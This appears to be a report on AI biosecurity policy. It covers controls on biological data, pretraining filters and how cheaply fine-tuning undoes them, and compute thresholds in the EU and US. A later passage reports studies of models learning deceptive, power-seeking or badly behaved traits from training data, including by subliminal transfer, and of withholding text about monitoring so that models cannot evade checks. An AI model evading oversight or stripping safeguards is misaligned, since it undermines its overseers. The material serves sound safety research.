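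Synthetic data can replace experimental data more easily in some areas of biology than in others. Rivera counts about a million computed protein structures alongside some 230,000 that laboratories determined by experiment over 40 years, and the BDL framework treats the computed structures of viral proteins like the measured ones. But the programs that compute these structures learned from those decades of experiments. A model's prediction of how easily a virus passes between people, by contrast, remains a guess until someone tests it. Synthetic data is therefore probably a weak substitute for functional measurements at present. It would become a strong one if a model trained on the real measurements leaked, because anyone with the model could use it to label as many new examples as they wanted.

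People can also piece together restricted information from data they are allowed to download. Judd (2026), in a memo for the Engineering Biology Research Consortium, warns that combining individually low-risk records can reveal characteristics of a pathogen that cannot be learned from any single repository. A scheme that classifies datasets one at a time could miss this risk. The alerts for unusual behaviour would help if they covered combinations of datasets, but monitoring is not compulsory for data at BDL-0.

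A state with its own laboratories can repeat the experiments that produced the data. Homeland Security Newswire's *Building a Defense-in-Depth Biosecurity Strategy for the AI Era*, a summary of a report by the research organisation RAND, says that well-resourced groups might be immune to access controls and that governments would have to deter them in other ways. A beginner, by contrast, may not manage to train a biological model even with the data. Data controls do the most to limit people in between, who can fine-tune a model but cannot run experiments on viruses. Yassif expects general AI agents to make biological models much easier for non-experts to use, so this group will probably grow.

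### Open science and the COVID-19 test

Researchers developing vaccines and treatments for a virus need the same data that could help someone enhance it. Rivera adds that biological data is already scarce compared with the text available to language models, so losing some of it does more harm. Restrictions also affect small laboratories most, because rich or well-connected ones can produce their own datasets or obtain special permission. Rivera nonetheless accepts narrow controls on sensitive data and cites as a model NIH's *All of Us* programme, which links people's genomes to their medical histories. Researchers take a course, pass an exam and agree to a code of conduct, and their institution takes responsibility for what they do. They request access once and then only describe each new project, and the programme provides cloud computing. A TRE run this way could leave a small laboratory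 better equipped than before.

Bloomfield and colleagues argue that controlling access to dangerous data might also make other parts of science more open. If outsiders cannot get the data they would need to fine-tune a model for harm, developers have less reason to keep the model's weights closed. This works only as long as the data does not leak.

Keeping research fast during an outbreak is a harder problem. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026), a blog post by a University of Virginia researcher who admires the framework, applies it to early 2020. Scientists shared the first genome of the new coronavirus openly on 10 January. Within weeks, laboratories around the world were studying how the virus attaches to human cells, and Moderna and BioNTech were using such data to choose vaccine candidates before the World Health Organization declared a pandemic in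 March. Much of that work might have fallen under BDL-3 or BDL-4. The outbreak exemption would have covered it, but only after an expert panel decided that the outbreak was serious. Nobody knew then how far the virus would spread, and the panel might not yet have met.

The objection is weaker for the genome. Its sequence would have been at BDL-1, where a user needs an account and the provider keeps a log, so access need not have taken more than a few minutes. A delay in access to the functional studies, however, could have led to deaths. Advance approval would remove much of that delay. If vaccine developers already held something like the *All of Us* passport, they could start on restricted data the same day, without an exemption. Researchers without a passport would still have to wait, and many of the people who did useful work in 2020 had never studied a coronavirus before.

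Governments could instead make data about any new human pathogen open by default until a panel restricts it. This would solve the problem of speed, but when the outbreak ended, the panel could restrict only new data, not the measurements that laboratories had already published. Each pandemic would then release a large set of high-level data about a virus known to be capable of causing one. Advance approval seems better for BDL-4, while the open default may suit the lower levels, where each release adds less to what is already available.

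### Other kinds of dangerous data

The same approach could work outside biology where a dangerous capability depends on particular data, few people can produce that data, most of it is still private, and it has no substitute. Nuclear weapons design comes close, and governments have kept that information secret for decades. Some chemical data might also qualify. Rivera mentions data on the toxicity of small molecules as something governments might restrict, although drug developers need it to keep medicines safe.

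Restricting access to data is poorly suited to keeping models from learning computer hacking. A model can learn to find software flaws from ordinary code, which is public and used throughout the software industry. It can also make its own exercises, because running an attack on a test machine shows immediately whether the attack works. A company's private list of unrepaired flaws still deserves protection, but mainly because an attacker could use it directly.

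Malfunctions such as the deleted backups are out of reach altogether, because they take only ordinary skills.

Hausenloy and colleagues also suggest limiting the supply of good data to slow the growth of AI in general. They cite estimates that developers will run out of suitable public data between 2026 and 2032, after which new human-made data could become a bottleneck. They doubt that the bottleneck would last, because synthetic data may improve and new methods may need less data. A general limit on data would be as imprecise as a limit on compute and much harder to enforce.

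### Adoption by October 2026

No government or funder appears to have adopted Biosecurity Data Levels, although this is more certain for the United States than for other countries. Bloomfield and colleagues report that more than 100 researchers endorsed data controls after a conference marking 50 years since the Asilomar meeting on genetic engineering. Axios describes this as support for the framework itself, which their paper does not claim.

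The closest American rule concerns experiments. The United States Government's *Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), issued on 20 July, bans federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research, which makes a biological agent more harmful in specified ways. The policy does not cover purely computational work, even the design of new agents, unless a foreign country, institution or person of concern is involved. Still, it may reduce the supply of the most dangerous data, because its list of outcomes includes greater transmissibility and resistance to immunity, much as BDL-4 does. Stopping these experiments prevents the creation of data that could be stolen, but it also deprives vaccine researchers of that data, so the ban hinders science more than an access rule would. The ban does not apply to privately funded experiments. Agencies have yet to settle the details.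 The policy gives them 180 days to issue guidance, until January 2027, while NIH's notice to grantees, *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), gives 120.

NIH restricts some genomic data, but for a different purpose. According to the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, NIH has cut off access to certain databases to keep foreign adversaries, chiefly China, from exploiting data that American taxpayers paid for (FDD, 2026). Those rules depend on who the user is, whereas a BDL depends first on what the data could teach a model. *Deterrence by Resilience*, a Harvard report from August 2026, recommends that the US government set up an office for biological data and extend access controls to high-risk datasets (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026).

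An American law would not be enough, because a laboratory in any country can put a dataset online. Bloomfield and colleagues accept that the framework can last only if every country with major biological laboratories adopts similar rules. The United States could make a useful start, since most high-level data originates there, according to the summary of the podcast *Why Data Governance Is the Key to AI Biosecurity* (Rozenshtein, Pannu and Bloomfield, 2026). NIH could also attach conditions to its grants without waiting for Congress. Until some authority acts, developers decide whether to train on dangerous data. Jassi Pannu of Johns Hopkins University, a co-author of the framework, told Axios that some developers now make their best guess about the risk and leave viral data out of training.

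## Removing dangerous data before training

A developer can filter virus data out of its own copy of the training data without a new law or anyone's permission. Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025) cites OpenAI's statement that it filtered harmful text, above all hazardous knowledge about biosecurity, out of the pretraining data for the open-weight model it released that year. Outsiders rarely learn more than this about a company's filtering. Stella Biderman of EleutherAI, a nonprofit research laboratory, told Fortune that companies keep the details of pretraining secret for competitive reasons and because of copyright risks. Most of the public evidence on whether filtering works therefore comes from a few experiments on fairly small models.

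### A keyword list and a classifier

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) give the most detailed account in *Deep Ignorance*. The researchers, from EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, tested whether a model that is never trained on text about a dangerous subject is harder to misuse than one that is trained on such text and then given safety training. In place of real weapons knowledge, they used the subject matter of WMDP-Bio, a public multiple-choice test, written by specialists, on virology, genetic engineering and bioweapons. Its questions, such as which virus is good at carrying genes into both dividing and non-dividing cells, are related to dangerous knowledge but harmless in themselves.

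Filtering starts with a keyword search. Llama 3.3 70B, a language model, extracted key terms from 24,453 documents on the test's subjects. The list has about 6,000 terms, according to EleutherAI's blog post on the project, *Deep Ignorance*. A program then searches more than 400 million documents for these terms. About 92% of the documents contain fewer than two and go straight into the training set. The search runs on ordinary processors and costs almost nothing.

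A classifier then checks the documents that the search flagged. The team built it by fine-tuning ModernBERT-Large, a small language model, on 198,184 labelled examples to distinguish the target material from ordinary biology. It gives each document a probability of being target material, and the program drops those above a cut-off. A guide for poultry farmers might contain two of the keywords and still pass. Because the classifier processes only the flagged documents, it took an estimated 0.83% of the compute used to train the main model. The whole filtering run lasted a day and a half on 80 Nvidia H100 chips.

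O'Brien and colleagues trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights and on 550 billion tokens. By the usual rule of thumb, one such run takes about 2.3 × 10²² FLOP, around a three-hundredth of what Apertus took. They trained a baseline model on unfiltered data and the others on data passed through either a strong or a weak filter. For the main stage of pretraining, both filters used only the keyword list and removed every document it flagged, 8.42% of the total. The filters differed only in the last 50 billion tokens, which contained more instructive and specialised text. There the strong filter again removed every flagged document (9.36% of the total), while the weak filter used the classifier to restore some of them and removed 4.96%. The researchers repeated some of the remaining text for the filtered models so that all the models trained on the same number of tokens.

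The team chose to remove too much rather than too little. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) reports that this filtering found 98% of the relevant documents, but that only 44% of what it flagged was relevant, so more than half of the discarded text was harmless.

### What the filtered models could still answer

Someone who always picks the longest answer on WMDP-Bio gets 46% right, against 25% for random guessing. O'Brien and colleagues therefore removed every question that three other models could answer from the options alone, which left 868. They also made a harder version of the test, in which the model never sees the options together and the testers check which answer it rates as most probable.

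On the harder version, the filtered models did no better than chance. On the multiple-choice version, they did worse than the baseline, as intended, but still scored slightly higher than models with the best safeguards from post-training. The team found no overall loss on tests of everyday physical reasoning, reading comprehension and 53 academic and professional subjects outside the filtered area. These tests are fairly coarse, and O'Brien and colleagues accept that removing so much text may have effects that standard benchmarks do not detect.

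O'Brien and colleagues compared filtering with a safeguard called circuit breaking. The developer first trains a model on unfiltered data, then trains it further so that dangerous text no longer produces the internal activity it used to, while harmless text still does. A variant adds training against simulated attacks. Circuit breaking and filtering performed about equally when the researchers only put questions to the finished model, but differed when they acted as attackers who had the model's weights.

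The main attack fine-tuned each model on the kind of text the filter had removed. Earlier safeguards had typically failed within a few hundred steps (adjustments of the weights). This attack ran for about 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens, and the filtered models resisted it more than ten times as well as the others. They also did best against every other form of tampering except an attack that altered the model's internal activity directly. That attack worked surprisingly well on multiple-choice questions but failed on the harder version, so it may have improved the model's guessing without teaching it any biology.

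A milder test, fine-tuning the models on Wikipedia articles unrelated to the target subject, may matter more to ordinary users. This quickly disabled circuit breaking, while the filtered models showed no more knowledge of the subject than before. Companies often fine-tune open-weight models on their own documents, so they could remove the circuit-breaking safeguard without meaning to. Circuit breaking probably fails because post-training mostly hides knowledge, so almost any change to the model can expose it again.

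O'Brien and colleagues also tested whether teaching models false biology would work better than filtering alone. They had another model write false versions of the 24,453 documents behind the keyword list and mixed these into the last stage of training. This did not help, and the false documents often raised the filtered models' test scores. Perhaps text that only sounded like biology helped the models guess.

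### When the missing text comes back as a prompt

A filtered model can still use dangerous knowledge that someone includes in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions from the summaries of biology papers and asked each one twice, once alone and once with the summary attached. With the summary, the filtered models did well because they could understand the text even though they hadn't learned the subject in training.

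Circuit breaking was better here, because it also disrupts how a model processes dangerous text in a prompt. A model with both safeguards resisted more kinds of attack than a model with either one alone. But no combination withstood an attacker who fine-tuned the model and also supplied the dangerous text.

O'Brien and colleagues point out that anyone who can find the right passage can also read it without a model, so the model may not add much. This is true when the answer is stated in one sentence of one paper. It is less reassuring when the answer has to be put together from thirty papers that a beginner cannot follow, which is the kind of work agents with search tools are built to do. If the model is closed, its ability to use dangerous information it retrieves can also be useful. A developer could connect a filtered model to a database of dual-use papers for approved researchers and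 give everyone else the filtered model alone.

### Protein models

Filtering is also the usual safeguard for models that learn from biological sequences. The developers of Evo 2, a DNA model, excluded the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes from its training data. The developers of ESM3, a protein model, removed a large set of viral proteins from the training data of its open version. They found that this version was much worse at predicting how mutations affect viral proteins but only slightly worse on other proteins. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) note that nobody had measured how hard it is to undo such a filter. An earlier team fine-tuned Evo 2 on the excluded genomes and improved some of its dual-use abilities, but had no unfiltered Evo 2 to compare it with.

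Maiwald and colleagues therefore trained both kinds. They used the design of ESM-2, a widely used protein model that learns by guessing hidden amino acids (the building blocks of a protein) from the ones around them. Their models had between 8 million and 3 billion weights, and they trained each one on about 315 billion tokens. The broadest filter removed all viral proteins and their close relatives from other organisms, which together made up 4.8% of the entries. The narrowest removed only proteins from viruses that infect humans, which made up 0.11%.

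Filtering made every model worse at guessing amino acids in viral proteins, and the effect was greater in larger models. On non-viral proteins the difference was negligible. The researchers also tested how well the models predicted the effects of mutations, using the correlation between each model's ranking of mutations and the ranking from laboratory measurements, where 1 is perfect agreement. From the smallest model to the largest, this correlation on viral proteins rose by 0.196 without filtering and by 0.071 when all viral proteins were removed from the training data. On non-viral proteins it rose by 0.232 and 0.231 respectively. A developer who filters the data and then builds a larger model therefore gets nearly all of the improvement on non-viral proteins but about a third of it on viral ones.

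They then fine-tuned the filtered models on the missing sequences until they matched the unfiltered ones. The table shows the computation and money this took for the broadest filter and the group of viral proteins that took longest, which came mostly from viruses that infect bacteria. Dollar figures for the smaller models are calculated at the price per operation that Maiwald and colleagues used for the largest. An exaFLOP is 10¹⁸ operations.

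| Weights | Compute to recover | Approximate cost of chip time |
|---|---|---|
| 8 million and 35 million | Under 0.04 exaFLOP | Under 15 cents |
| 150 million | 0.29 to 0.44 exaFLOP | $1 to $1.50 |
| 650 million | 4.1 to 4.6 exaFLOP | $14 to $15 |
| 3 billion | 14 to 24 exaFLOP | $47 to $79 |

Recovery cost even less for the more worrying viruses. Models with 650 million weights regained their performance on the proteins of pathogens of concern for about $4 to $6, and on influenza A proteins for at most $2. Recovery slightly reduced performance on non-viral proteins. When Maiwald and colleagues then trained a recovered model and an unfiltered one on laboratory measurements, the two performed almost equally well, so the recovery was not superficial.

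The average loss on viral proteins also hides large differences between families. Retroviruses, which include HIV, accounted for about 77.5% of the damage to the largest model's guesses of amino acids. They were also the only family for which the researchers could be confident that predictions of mutations got worse. For the influenza family, that loss was 0.018, close to zero. The filter would do very little for a biosecurity official concerned mainly with pandemic influenza, despite the good headline result.

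In models with 650 million weights, though, the narrower filters mostly affected the families they removed. A developer could therefore drop a few families and keep the rest, which Maiwald and colleagues see as encouraging for rules that restrict only some viral data. They trained each model only once, for fewer steps than the original ESM-2, and used a design that handles viral proteins relatively badly. Longer training would probably have widened the gap. Their scores measure how well the models handle viral proteins, and nobody yet knows how to convert them into a risk of harm.

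### The most resistant safeguard, for under $100

Maiwald and colleagues call strict filtering the most tamper-resistant safeguard developed so far for open-weight models. They also estimate that undoing the filter in *Deep Ignorance* would cost less than $100. They base this on one of O'Brien and colleagues' fine-tuning runs, which took about ten hours on a single H200 chip and would cost $50 at $5 an hour.

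The two teams describe this run differently. O'Brien and colleagues say their models resisted up to 10,000 steps, while Maiwald and colleagues treat 10,000 steps as roughly what it takes to restore the lost performance. If the filtered models had not fully caught up when the run stopped, $50 is too low. But twice as many steps would still cost only $100, and O'Brien and colleagues say that anyone able to run a hundred steps could almost certainly run thousands.

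Both statements about filtering are true because "most resistant" compares it with other safeguards, which are very weak. Filtering can be much harder to undo than they are and still not stop an attacker. The margin also varies between experiments. Shilov and colleagues needed 325 to 350 steps to undo filtering and 50 to undo unlearning.

Filtering takes little training to undo because the attacker does not have to repeat pretraining. The filtered model has already learned the rest, including grammar, chemistry and the general patterns of proteins, so the attacker only has to train it on what was removed. The attack in *Deep Ignorance* used about one token for every 1,800 in pretraining. For the largest protein model, recovery took at most 0.4% as many tokens as pretraining.

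These prices cover only chips. Some attackers do not know how to fine-tune a model, though this obstacle shrinks as tools improve. Getting the data may be a bigger obstacle. O'Brien and colleagues cite a cost of more than $200,000 for making the WMDP datasets and tests, and they expect a really dangerous collection to be harder to assemble because few people have the expertise. They already had the documents for their own attack. Protein sequences, by contrast, are mostly in public archives, so for models like ESM-2, chip time is nearly the whole cost.

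Filtering dangerous material out of training data protects for about as long as that material stays hard to get. It offers little protection when the material is free to download, and possibly a good deal when it is unpublished. The case for filtering therefore relies on rules about who may obtain the data.

### Finer filters and larger models

Anthropic researchers Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, used a classifier to remove information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from training data, then trained models from scratch on the rest. Accuracy on a test of harmful capabilities, measured relative to random guessing, fell by 33%, and the models kept their useful abilities. An unofficial web summary with the same title gives the scores as 33.7% before filtering and 30.8% after. If guessing scores 25%,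 the unfiltered model was 8.7 points better than guessing and the filtered one 5.8 points better, a drop of one third. A model that starts so close to guessing has little dangerous knowledge to lose, so the study is weak evidence about stronger models.

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, studied how the effect of filtering changes with scale. Their models, with 61 million to 1.8 billion weights, were too small to show dangerous abilities, so they tried to remove medical knowledge while keeping biology. They also filtered individual tokens instead of whole documents, because useful and unwanted text often appear together. For example, if an article on growing vegetables in water mentions food poisoning in one sentence, a document filter has to keep or drop the whole article. Models can also learn from such fragments. GPT-2, an early OpenAI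 model, picked up some French from short quotations in English pages.

Rathi and Radford used a classifier to mark each medical token in the training data. In one version of the method, the model still reads the marked tokens, but its weights do not change in response to them. In the other, a blank replaces them. When tokens were blanked out for the largest model, a model trained on unfiltered text needed only about 1/7,000 of the compute to predict medical text equally well. When whole documents were filtered out instead, it needed about 1/30. Both effects grew with model size. The filtered models scored near chance on two medical examinations, and outside medicine their performance fell only slightly, and only in biology.

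Resistance to fine-tuning improved less. An attacker needed 13 times as many tokens to undo blanking as to undo unlearning, but only 1.5 times as many to undo document filtering. The margin for document filtering is far below the one in *Deep Ignorance*, although the subjects, models and unlearning method all differed. These results suggest that the advantage of filtering depends a lot on how it is done.

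The two studies of scale disagree on whether larger models need less fine-tuning as a share of pretraining, as Rathi and Radford found, or more, as Maiwald and colleagues found. Part of the disagreement may arise because Rathi and Radford gave larger models more pretraining text, so the share could fall even if the number of fine-tuning tokens rose. Maiwald and colleagues gave every model the same amount. Neither team tested models close to the size of a frontier model, and Rathi and Radford warn that the trend could reverse, because a very capable model might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples that a filter misses.

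Filters miss some examples. The best token classifier in the study disagreed with its reference labels about 11% of the time. When Rathi and Radford added random mistakes, the first few did the most harm. A developer can compensate by removing everything even faintly suspicious, and a large enough model will still learn the permitted subjects from what is left, though somewhat less well. The classifier is also built to detect text about medicine rather than text that makes a model better at medicine, and some text that does so may not mention medicine at all.

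After training to refuse medical questions, the models with blanked-out tokens refused them about twice as often as unfiltered models did and hardly ever refused anything else. This result mostly removes a common worry about filtering, that a model trained without material on a subject might fail to recognise questions it should refuse. The models probably only had to detect that the material was unlike their training data. Models trained on filtered documents did badly, refusing ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones.

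### Knowledge in removable weights

A developer that filters out dangerous data could train a second, unfiltered model for vaccine researchers and other trusted users, but that would mean paying for another full training run. Two groups have tried to produce both models from a single run by steering the dangerous knowledge into a known part of the network and then deleting that part.

Shilov and colleagues, most of them connected with Anthropic, reserved a small set of weights for the unwanted subject. When the model trains on text labelled as belonging to that subject, only the reserved weights change. When it trains on text labelled as safe, the reserved weights are switched off, so the rest of the network learns to work without them. Text with no clear label trains the whole network. After training, the developer sets the reserved weights to zero.

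This copes with labelling mistakes much better than filtering does. In one test, researchers trained a model on children's stories in English and Spanish while trying to keep it from learning Spanish, and left a fifth of the Spanish text unlabelled. The finished model learned about as much Spanish from the 144 million unlabelled tokens as an ordinary model would have learned from 965,000, less than 1% as many. Once the reserved weights are good at Spanish, Spanish text mostly changes those weights, whether or not it is labelled. The percentage also fell as the models grew, although the largest had only 64 million weights.

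They then removed biology from a 254-million-weight model trained on Wikipedia. At the same level of general ability, it was worse at biology than models trained on filtered articles, and restoring its biology took 350 steps of fine-tuning, as many as for the model trained with the strictest filter. The method needed about 5% more compute to reach the same general performance, compared with 0.83% for the classifier in *Deep Ignorance*. On a frontier model, the extra 5% could cost millions of dollars.

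Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues added several removable modules to one network in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026). A model with 800 million weights had separate modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, an uncommon programming language that stood in for a company's private code. Text on virology always trains the virology module but trains the shared network only half the time. On general text, the training program sometimes switches on a module at random so that the shared network works with or without it. The same set of weights could then provide a hospital laboratory with the virology module and a security firm with the cybersecurity module.

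The modular model came close to separately filtered models, both in the knowledge it kept and the knowledge it lost, at sizes from 50 million to 5 billion weights, and it took one training run instead of five. Roland and colleagues also report that it resisted fine-tuning about as well as the filtered models did. But they attacked it with only about half a million tokens, some 600 times fewer than O'Brien and colleagues used, so the result shows resistance to a casual attacker at most.

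Removable modules suit a developer that keeps its weights private, because it can decide which modules to run for each customer. Before releasing the weights openly, it has to delete the modules, which leaves the released model in much the same position as a filtered one. The complete version still exists on the developer's machines, where a thief could take all the modules at once, whereas a developer that filtered its only model has no such copy. Like filtering, both methods are also weak when someone supplies the missing text in a prompt.

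### Knowledge and conduct

All of these experiments removed knowledge. It is less clear whether the choice of data can also change a model's propensities, such as how readily it insults people or goes along with a harmful request.

Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) argue in *Safety Pretraining* that unsafe patterns are hard to remove once a model has learned them. They therefore tried to make models safe from the start, beginning with a classifier that separates unsafe text from safe text. The results were mixed. O'Brien and colleagues report that models trained without toxic and harmful text were sometimes easier to trick into bad behaviour than models trained on unfiltered data, even after safety training. They also ran their own attacks on these models and found that filtering did not reliably make the models harder to corrupt by fine-tuning.

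Maini and colleagues suspected that a model needs some exposure to harmful behaviour in order to avoid it. O'Brien and colleagues think this is true of propensities but not of precise knowledge. A fact about how a particular virus spreads comes from a small number of documents, and a model cannot work it out without them. But a model can learn a propensity such as rudeness from millions of ordinary arguments, so removing the worst examples mainly makes it worse at recognising abuse. The distinction fits the results so far but remains a hypothesis, since nobody has removed knowledge and propensities from the same model under the same conditions.

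Adding or removing text about AI itself may work better. Training data includes a lot of fiction and commentary in which AI systems deceive people and seize power, and some researchers fear that models learn from it how an AI is expected to behave. Tice and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Pretraining* by training models on different amounts of such material. Models behaved worse when trained on more documents about badly behaved AI, and better when trained on more documents about well-behaved AI. Later safety training weakened the effect without removing it. Adding good examples, which a filter cannot do, therefore seems at least as useful as deleting bad ones. Rathi and Radford suggest using filtering to remove text about how researchers test and monitor models, so that a model has less information to use if it tries to evade those checks. They expect their results to apply here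 too but did not test this.

Filtering also works only if the unwanted influence is visible in the text. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) gave a model a trait, such as a fondness for owls, and had it write only sequences of numbers. A second model trained on those numbers also came to favour owls, even after the researchers had removed every sequence with a recognisable connection to the trait. The same happened with a model that had learned to behave badly. A keyword list or a classifier based on meaning would not flag such data.

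The effect appeared only when both models came from the same original model, which limits the danger. Apertus was probably not exposed, since the Llama and Qwen models that supplied some of its training answers have different origins. A company is more exposed if it trains its next assistant on text from its current one and starts from the same pretrained weights. To judge whether that text is safe, the company would need to know which model wrote it and how that model behaves, because reading the text would not be enough.

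## Using training compute to decide which models are regulated

Regulators cannot check how every developer filtered its data, tested its model and guarded its weights, so they have to choose which models to examine. Under the main laws on advanced AI, that choice depends largely on training compute. The thresholds now in law do not stop anyone from training a model, but a developer that crosses one takes on extra duties. Some people want to forbid the largest training runs, a ban that states would have to enforce by controlling the chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements, four of which specify a limit, between 10²⁴ and 10²⁷ FLOP.

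### Estimating the compute of a training run

For a language model, the usual estimate is

FLOP = 6 × weights × training tokens.

Training takes about six operations per weight per token. Two are for making a prediction, in which each weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition. The other four or so are for working out how to adjust the weights afterwards. Running a finished model, called inference, involves only the prediction, so it takes about two.

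A developer chooses both numbers before training starts and can therefore estimate the total in advance. The largest protein model that Maiwald and colleagues trained for their filtering experiments has 3 billion weights and learned from about 315 billion tokens:

6 × (3 × 10⁹) × (315 × 10⁹) ≈ 5.7 × 10²¹ FLOP.

This is about 1/1,800 of the European Union's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. To estimate costs, Maiwald and colleagues assumed that an H100 chip reaches 34% of its theoretical speed and rents for $4 an hour. One chip then performs about 1.2 × 10¹⁸ operations per hour, and pretraining the protein model would cost roughly $19,000. At the same prices, a run of 10²⁵ FLOP would cost about $33 million, which is consistent with the "tens of millions of Euros" given in the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024).

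The formula is approximate. For Apertus, it gave a figure about 7% below the one the team reported. If a model uses only some of its weights for each token, only those active weights count. Reinforcement learning, in which a model writes many answers and learns from their scores, adds the compute used to write those answers. Errors like these matter most when a model is close to a regulatory threshold.

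A bigger problem is that regulators get the training compute figures from the developers. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, found that the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom all lacked an independent technical way to check these figures or find out whether a developer had left out a training run. Cloud companies already record how many chips a customer uses and for how long, so a regulator with access to those records could catch a large discrepancy. A developer that owns its chips has no such outside record.

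### The laws in late 2026

| Law | Compute line | Test of company size | Main duties | Status in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10²⁵ FLOP | None | Notify the Commission, assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents | In force |
| California's SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ operations | Annual revenue above $500 million, for the heaviest duties | Publish a safety framework and a report on each new model, report critical safety incidents | In force |
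| New York's RAISE Act | More than 10²⁶ operations | Annual revenue above $500 million | Publish a safety framework, report safety incidents within 72 hours | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

The European law puts some duties, such as documentation, on most providers of general-purpose models, which can do a wide range of tasks. It adds the duties in the table for an upper tier of models with "systemic risk". A model belongs in that tier if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models, according to the recital reproduced in Hannes Snellman's *Chapter V*. Under the official text of *Article 51* on the European Commission's website, which includes amendments up to 27 July 2026, a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP is presumed to have such capabilities unless its provider shows otherwise. The Commission can also place a model below that threshold in the upper tier.

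*Article 52*, in the European Commission's text, sets out the procedure. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model reaching the compute threshold, or of learning that it will. With the notice, the provider may argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk. If the Commission rejects the argument, the duties apply. When the Commission has itself designated a model, the provider can ask it to reconsider after six months, but only with new reasons.

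The compute total covers more than pretraining. *Recital 111*, on the European Commission's website, includes fine-tuning, synthetic data generation and other work meant to improve the model before deployment. California also adds the compute from the developer's later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to that of the original training run.

The Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) cover people who modify another company's model. The Commission uses the guidelines for enforcement, although they do not bind the courts. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*, a person who modifies a model becomes a provider if the modification takes more than a third of the compute of the original training. The extra pretraining for Apertus 1.5 took about 8.4 × 10²³ FLOP by the usual formula,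 an eighth of the original total, so an outsider who did the same work would fall below the threshold. So would someone who undid the virus filter in the largest protein model, which took Maiwald and colleagues at most 0.4% of the pretraining compute. The one-third rule exempts small businesses that adapt a model to their own documents, but it also exempts people who remove a safeguard with little compute.

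In California, any company that trains a model above 10²⁶ operations must publish a report when it releases the model and tell the state about critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. Only a company that also had more than $500 million in revenue the year before, counting its affiliates, must write and publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. New York's legislature first passed a version of the RAISE Act that measured company size by spending on compute, with a $100 million threshold. The amended Act uses revenue instead.

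### The case for a first screen

In *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler argued that compute was the best available measure for identifying general-purpose models that deserve closer scrutiny. It rises with capability, a developer can calculate it early, and an outsider can in principle check it. They thought regulators should use compute to decide which developers to question, then rely on tests and risk assessments, rather than compute, to decide which safeguards a model needs.

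This limited role makes some errors tolerable. If a harmless model crosses the threshold, its developer loses time on paperwork and tests. Thousands of small developers still have nothing to report. Capability tests cannot easily replace the compute screen because they require a finished model, and according to the European recital, people may understand a model's full abilities better once it is on the market.

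Sara Hooker was much less favourable the same year in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*. She called the thresholds, as governments had written them, shortsighted and likely to fail. According to Ansari's summary, she holds that the relation between compute and risk is unstable and that more compute does not necessarily mean more risk. She also objected that thresholds ignore what people add to a model when they use it.

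Compute thresholds work only if training compute predicts capability well, capability predicts risk well, and both relationships hold long enough for a legislature to write a number into law.

### Compute and capability

Compute and capability are fairly strongly linked among language models of similar design and date. The unfiltered protein models that Maiwald and colleagues trained, which shared a single design, also improved with size. The link is weaker when a regulator has to compare different designs.

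The American executive order of 2023, since revoked, set a separate threshold of 10²³ operations for models trained mainly on biological data. AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structure of proteins and other molecules, exceeded it with 1.38 × 10²³ operations. RFdiffusion was trained with about 1/470 of the threshold amount, yet Rivera considers its ability to design new proteins potentially more hazardous than predicting structures. A threshold low enough to cover RFdiffusion would also have covered a great many harmless models. The protein model in the worked example used about 26 times as much compute as RFdiffusion.

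Small programs can also outperform large ones at a narrow task. Rivera looked at 72 models that predict how mutations affect a protein, ranked on the public benchmark ProteinGym. GEMME, a lightweight program with a few easily understood parameters, ranked tenth, ahead of some much larger protein language models.

When he wrote *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools*, Halstead could name only three public models that appeared to exceed the order's threshold for biological models. He says compute is less closely linked to risk for biological tools, partly because they differ from one another far more than chatbots do. He also points out that the EU's upper tier covers only general-purpose models, so a specialised biological tool would probably fall outside it however much compute it was trained with, though a system that combined a language model with a biological one could be covered.

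### Capability and risk

Two models can take the same compute to train and pose different risks. A compute threshold treats the filtered and unfiltered protein models alike, because both models in each pair used the same estimated compute. A developer's careful data filtering therefore doesn't affect how its model is regulated until someone examines the model more closely.

A model's danger also depends on who has access to it and what they can connect it to. The EU takes this into account when the Commission designates a model individually. The criteria in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex XIII* include the number of users and the tools available to the model, as well as its size and test results.

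General capability still matters for specialised risks. Halstead, like Yassif, thinks general AI systems could help novices use biological tools. A compute threshold for large language models may therefore cover the assistant that makes a small tool usable for them, even when the tool is far below any threshold. It does not help against a skilled scientist who can use the tool without the assistant.

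### Algorithmic progress

A fixed line also has to cope with the yearly fall in the compute that a given capability needs. Under the lowest and highest estimates that Barnett cites, a capability that costs 10²⁶ FLOP today would in three years cost

- at 3 times a year: 10²⁶ / 3³ ≈ 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP;
- at 60 times a year: 10²⁶ / 60³ ≈ 5 × 10²⁰ FLOP.

At the prices Maiwald and colleagues used, a run that costs about $330 million today would cost $12 million at the slower rate and about $1,500 at the faster one. The compute needed for the same capability would fall below the European threshold after about two years at the slower rate and in less than seven months at the faster one.

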